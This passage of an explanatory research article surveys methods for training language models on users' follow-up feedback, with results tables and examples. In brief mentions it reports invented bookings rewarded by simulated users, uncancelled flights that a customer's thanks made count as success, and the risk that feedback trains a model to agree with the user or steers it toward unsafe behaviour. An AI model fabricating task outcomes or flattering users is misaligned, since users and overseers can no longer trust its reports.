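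The method also needs no separate step to decide whether a message is feedback. When a user asked for a friendly email and then for a more formal version, words in the first email such as "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative signals. When the next message was instead "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero everywhere, so the unrelated question would barely have changed the model.

### Results on real conversations

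The researchers split about 14,000 conversations, which Shi and colleagues had selected because they contained feedback, into about 50,000 records. Each record has a conversation history, an answer and the user's next message. The table shows benchmark scores before and after training on these records. The last column gives the larger model's scores after training on the same number of conversations picked at random from WildChat.

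| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

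Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark, though the gains are small and reported without margins of error. Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse at hard prompts, which are mainly mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the follow-up.

The gains don't come from imitating ChatGPT's answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, since many of them came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. All the records were off-policy because ChatGPT wrote the answers. Training another copy with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations would still have been useful. If that copy had also improved, the content of the complaints could not have been the cause.

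The paper also proves that, under assumptions it calls "clearly idealized", the method increases the user's hidden satisfaction, apart from a correction term. It assumes that people choose their next message according to how much they will gain from it, and that the model updates by Bayes' rule, so that an answer becomes more probable once the model sees a follow-up that was likely to come after it.

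The second assumption conflicts with the example about water. A user is much more likely to write "I said YES or NO only" after a full sentence than after "YES". By Bayes' rule, the complaint should therefore make the full sentence *more* probable. The method works because the model instead treats the complaint as an instruction, which makes the sentence less probable. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments rather than the proof.

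### Is this feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues sorted follow-ups into praise and four kinds of complaint, and found them a poor training signal. They took conversations in which users had complained and used GPT-4o-mini to answer the original request again, with or without the complaint included. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with each kind of answer. GPT-4 scored the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

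| Test and model | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with it |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the easy questions but worsened them on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow explicit instructions less closely.

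This explanation is plausible because a complaint can add a requirement that wasn't in the original request. Suppose a user asks for a history of London's bridges and then complains that she wanted only the nineteenth century. An answer limited to that century is right after the complaint but wrong as a reply to the original request, and training on it teaches the model to leave things out. The complaint about YES or NO is safer to learn from because it repeats an instruction that was already in the request.

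Finding the feedback adds more errors. When GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn of 108 conversations, it missed 64% of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise can also be a poor training signal, because some users praised the model for breaking its safety rules, to encourage it to continue. Training with KTO to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones gave mixed results.

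In September 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests fail to show it. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 examples from real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. They also planted errors in good answers, for example by swapping cause and effect, so they knew what a correct fix looked like. On these answers, simulated feedback raised Gemini's rate from 86% to 96%.

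The researchers then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the one made without it had not. They asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answer was better. On the real conversations, it chose the fixed answer just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the judge seems to have favored. Models were also worse at judging problems that they could not fix on their own. If a model misses an error when revising, it may also miss it when judging.

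The evidence from real conversations is weaker than these figures suggest. A model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). It also judged revisions by whether they addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written in response to it. If some of those verdicts were wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro may sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer. The planted errors are better evidence, and the judge still failed to prefer the fixed answer in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases with planted errors.

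Judge bias can't easily explain the results of Liu and colleagues either. GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same instructions, yet complaints helped on one and hurt on the other.

The two papers also measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. They didn't train a model on the complaints, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test, of whether training on repaired answers improves replies to other people's requests. Unlike Don-Yehiya and colleagues, they also kept complaints that reflected one person's taste. So the complaints probably contain useful information, but a developer has to select them carefully before training.

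### A year of nightly training

Mistakes in reading feedback matter more when a model trains on its own recent work, because each version produces the next version's training examples. *Learning through Discernment*, a November 2026 study by Sirisilp Kongsilp, followed this process over 127 training runs, the longest of which simulated a year. Each day, a small model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, the model trained on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes.

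Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a suitable product. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week, and the one run that lasted a year ended at 61. When the model judged its own attempts after receiving the user's reaction, its score peaked at about 52 on day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

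Kongsilp then trained a separate scoring model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version gave high scores to polite messages even when the assistant had failed. One simulated shopper, for whom the assistant had bought nothing, wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The scoring model gave this the top score, and the failed attempt became a training example. Three of the five runs with this version learned from such messages on the first night, fell to between 0 and 3 points the next day, and never recovered.

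A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of its five runs were at 53 to 60, close to the runs that used the true outcome, but by day 60 those four had dropped to between 9 and 22. Clear verdicts were rare, so the model learned from only about two examples a day, and few of the examples in those four runs were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why the runs declined.

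Across 97 runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted examples tended to score lower on day 14, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. The correlation was −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome.

The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that used a separate reader trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run had never accepted an example. However, training may look more fragile in the shop than it is elsewhere, because the model learned little there besides how to complete a purchase, so a few bad examples could teach it to stop buying altogether.

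In the customer-service runs, the model changed bookings and orders in a database that the simulated customers could not see, so no reader could reliably tell from their messages whether it had succeeded. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not cancelled them. The reader correctly recognised the thanks, but 80% of the examples it accepted were failures. Simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues rewarded invented bookings for the same reason.

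After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on failures that customers had thanked the model for may not explain the whole decline, because training on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, and there were only three runs of each kind. The two kinds of training differed most clearly on airline tasks, where the model trained on true successes reached 35% and the one trained on customers' reactions fell to 2%. A company could avoid much of this by checking the database before counting a customer's thanks as evidence of success.

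### Complaints that hold for everyone

Even a correctly understood complaint may reflect only one person's taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each complaint they had found contained something that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. It judged that 47.9% did, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its judgments. If a developer trained a shared model on every complaint, about half of them would therefore be personal preference rather than general correction.

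Shi and colleagues wanted their model to learn what most users prefer, so for their test set they grouped similar requests and kept those whose preferences were most typical of the group. Variety among users also helps. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 people who contributed a few conversations each than from the same amount of data from ten people.

One message can also mix both kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, published in August, therefore divide each message into parts and compare each part with the original request:

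- A **Fix** is something that every fully correct answer must do.
- A **Spec** is a refinement that some correct answers include and others don't.
- A **Null** gives no reliable guidance about the original request, for example because it is vague or starts a new task.

Suppose the tenant from the first section replies, "You left out that I'm only home on Thursday. Make it friendlier, then translate it into Polish." Restoring Thursday is a Fix, because any good short version of her email must include it. The friendlier tone is a Spec, since a formal email would also have met her original request, and the translation is a Null.

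Li and colleagues train two small sets of extra weights on top of an unchanged model. They train the first set on Fixes, using the self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues with only the Fix as the follow-up, so that the correction becomes the default. They train the second set on Specs to take the request and the draft answer and either leave the draft alone or suggest a change, which the first set carries out.

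With simulated feedback, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the MemoryBench benchmark from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from whole messages raised it only to 49.6. On another model, sending Fixes and Specs through the same training path lowered the score from 53.2 to 51.1, which supports keeping them separate. However, the full system gets a second chance to improve some answers, which the simpler method does not.

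Real feedback was much less informative than simulated feedback. For Qwen3-8B, 19% of the parts in real messages were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Nulls. Another model judged whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. Simulated feedback met all four criteria in 97% of cases, but real feedback did so in only 50%. Methods that work well with simulated users may therefore gain less from real ones. With real conversations, the system still improved at following instructions and answering open-ended questions, but its score on a knowledge test hardly changed.

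A Spec differs somewhat from a personal preference because the second set of weights receives the request and the draft but no information about who is asking. It can learn that emails to landlords often benefit from a friendlier tone, but not that a particular tenant always wants one.

### Adapting the model to one person

A developer can group the same records by user to learn each person's preferences. The simpler way to use them is to keep one model for everyone and give it a written summary of each user's preferences, as Jin and colleagues do with their personas. Giving the persona to the model trained on rewrites when it answered raised its win rate for personalisation from 54.6% to 62.5%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 45.5% to 44.5%.

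The personas also show why a single default can't suit everyone. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer detailed answers and 36% concise ones. If a shared model learned the more common preference, it would give more than a third of users longer answers than they wanted.

The other way is to change the weights for each person. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied their token signal to the follow-ups of one simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. The judge preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. In another run, the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, and the model quickly adapted. A larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

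These users were unusually easy to learn from. Their instructions were to comment only on whether the answer matched their preferences, and they commented after every answer. In the summarising test, the same model played the user and judged the results, and it was instructed to ignore factual errors. Real people complain less consistently, and often about several things at once.

Errors are also harder to correct in a personal model, because no other users' feedback can outweigh them. Kongsilp's shopping models, which each served a single simulated user, collapsed after learning from as few as one misread farewell. Someone who objects whenever the model disagrees could train it to agree. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest that the prompt containing the follow-up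 could also include principles for interpreting it. A developer could also limit the risk by letting personal feedback change only tone, length and format, and by testing each adapted model on questions of fact and safety before the user gets it.
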